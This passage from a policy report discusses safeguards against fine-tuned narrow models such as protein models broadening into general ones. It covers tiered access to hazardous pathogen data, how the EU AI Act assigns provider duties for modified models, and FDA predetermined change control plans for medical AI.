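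A fine-tuning service might also benefit from making its protein model hard to train on English. A protein model would learn most school subjects through language, so this would make it hard to broaden in many subjects at once. No one seems to have tested this on a protein model. The model would still have to learn new proteins easily, or customers would have no reason to fine-tune it. A customer could also get around the restriction by using another language or a code.

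Keeping each customer's training in a separate adapter is a more modest safeguard. If the host later found that the model had learned contract law, it could detach the adapter and restore the original model. Sorting the new knowledge into separate adapters by subject would be harder, because Roland and colleagues found that LoRA adapters for different fields generally worked worse when several were active together.

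### Controlling the hazardous data

If hazardous data are hard to get, a customer will find it harder to add the most dangerous knowledge to a broadened model. The pathogen-data paper sorts biological data into five levels by how much they might help a model gain dangerous abilities.

| Level | Type of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | Open, with optional monitoring |
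| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that they bring their code to. Staff would check what leaves the system, and the rules would bar anyone from exporting the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

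These systems are expensive, particularly if they have enough computing power to train large models, so the paper recommends public funding to let small laboratories use them. It also recommends lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly saves lives.

The rules would cover only newly created data, so viral sequences that are already public would stay public. They would also deliberately exempt textbooks and ordinary protein measurements. The paper assumes that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to gain it, and says the levels would need revision if models can generalize from more limited data. The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues gives a small reason to doubt this assumption, since measurements of non-viral proteins improved their model's predictions about viral ones.

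### Does EU law notice when a model broadens?

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems by their intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. Lawmakers have postponed these rules to late 2027 or 2028 (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

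According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a customer can take over the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider in two ways that matter here:

- The customer changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.
- The customer makes a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk. This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

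Teaching a research protein model contract law would normally trigger neither rule. If the customer then sold the model as a tool for ranking job applicants, the new purpose would trigger the first rule, even if the model had needed no extra training. The second rule could apply to a protein model inside a high-risk medical product if harmless training made its diagnoses less accurate. Schnurr points out that a provider can reduce later reassessment by describing the system's scope and planned changes broadly at the start.

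The Act also has rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, use two signs to identify such a model: it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess model is outside the rules even if it took ten times as many operations to train, and a protein model that outputs only sequences should be too.

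As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. When every weight is trained and the model's size stays the same, that means a third of the original number of tokens. For talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, the threshold would be about 87 billion. Training it to repair software took an estimated 1.4 billion tokens, less than 2% of the threshold.

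If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original computing, the line for most models is a third of 10²³ operations. A seven-billion-weight model would reach it after about 800 billion tokens of full fine-tuning:

(10²³ / 3) / (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ tokens

The Commission set this threshold to identify major changes to models that are already general, so it is poorly suited to detecting when a narrow model becomes broad. A broadened protein model could still meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, because the guidelines allow exceptions for models that show real generality with less computing. Whoever developed it and sold it under their own name would then probably be its provider. When customers fine-tune through a hosted service, the guidelines treat control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding whether the host or the customer made the change.

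### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

US rules for medical devices come closer to a list of permitted training. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell an AI device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

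According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), changes outside the plan still require a new submission, and the plan must stay within the device's intended use. A manufacturer whose plan covered retraining on new chest X-rays could not use that plan to train the model on geography textbooks, even if the textbooks were harmless.

Without a predetermined change control plan, the test is looser. Manufacturers generally need a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer whose device only gained knowledge of geography would probably not need one if the device read X-rays as well as before and the manufacturer did not advertise the new skill. Neither rule covers a protein model that nobody sells as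 a medical device.

The law also helps prevent gradual drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer can often get a new device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. The U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

A fine-tuning service could use this arrangement by asking customers to name their data, tests and limits in advance, and by comparing every result with the original model. Customers who do routine work, such as monthly retraining on new protein measurements, would need only one approval. Exploratory researchers would find it harder, because they often don't know what data they will need until they see the first results.
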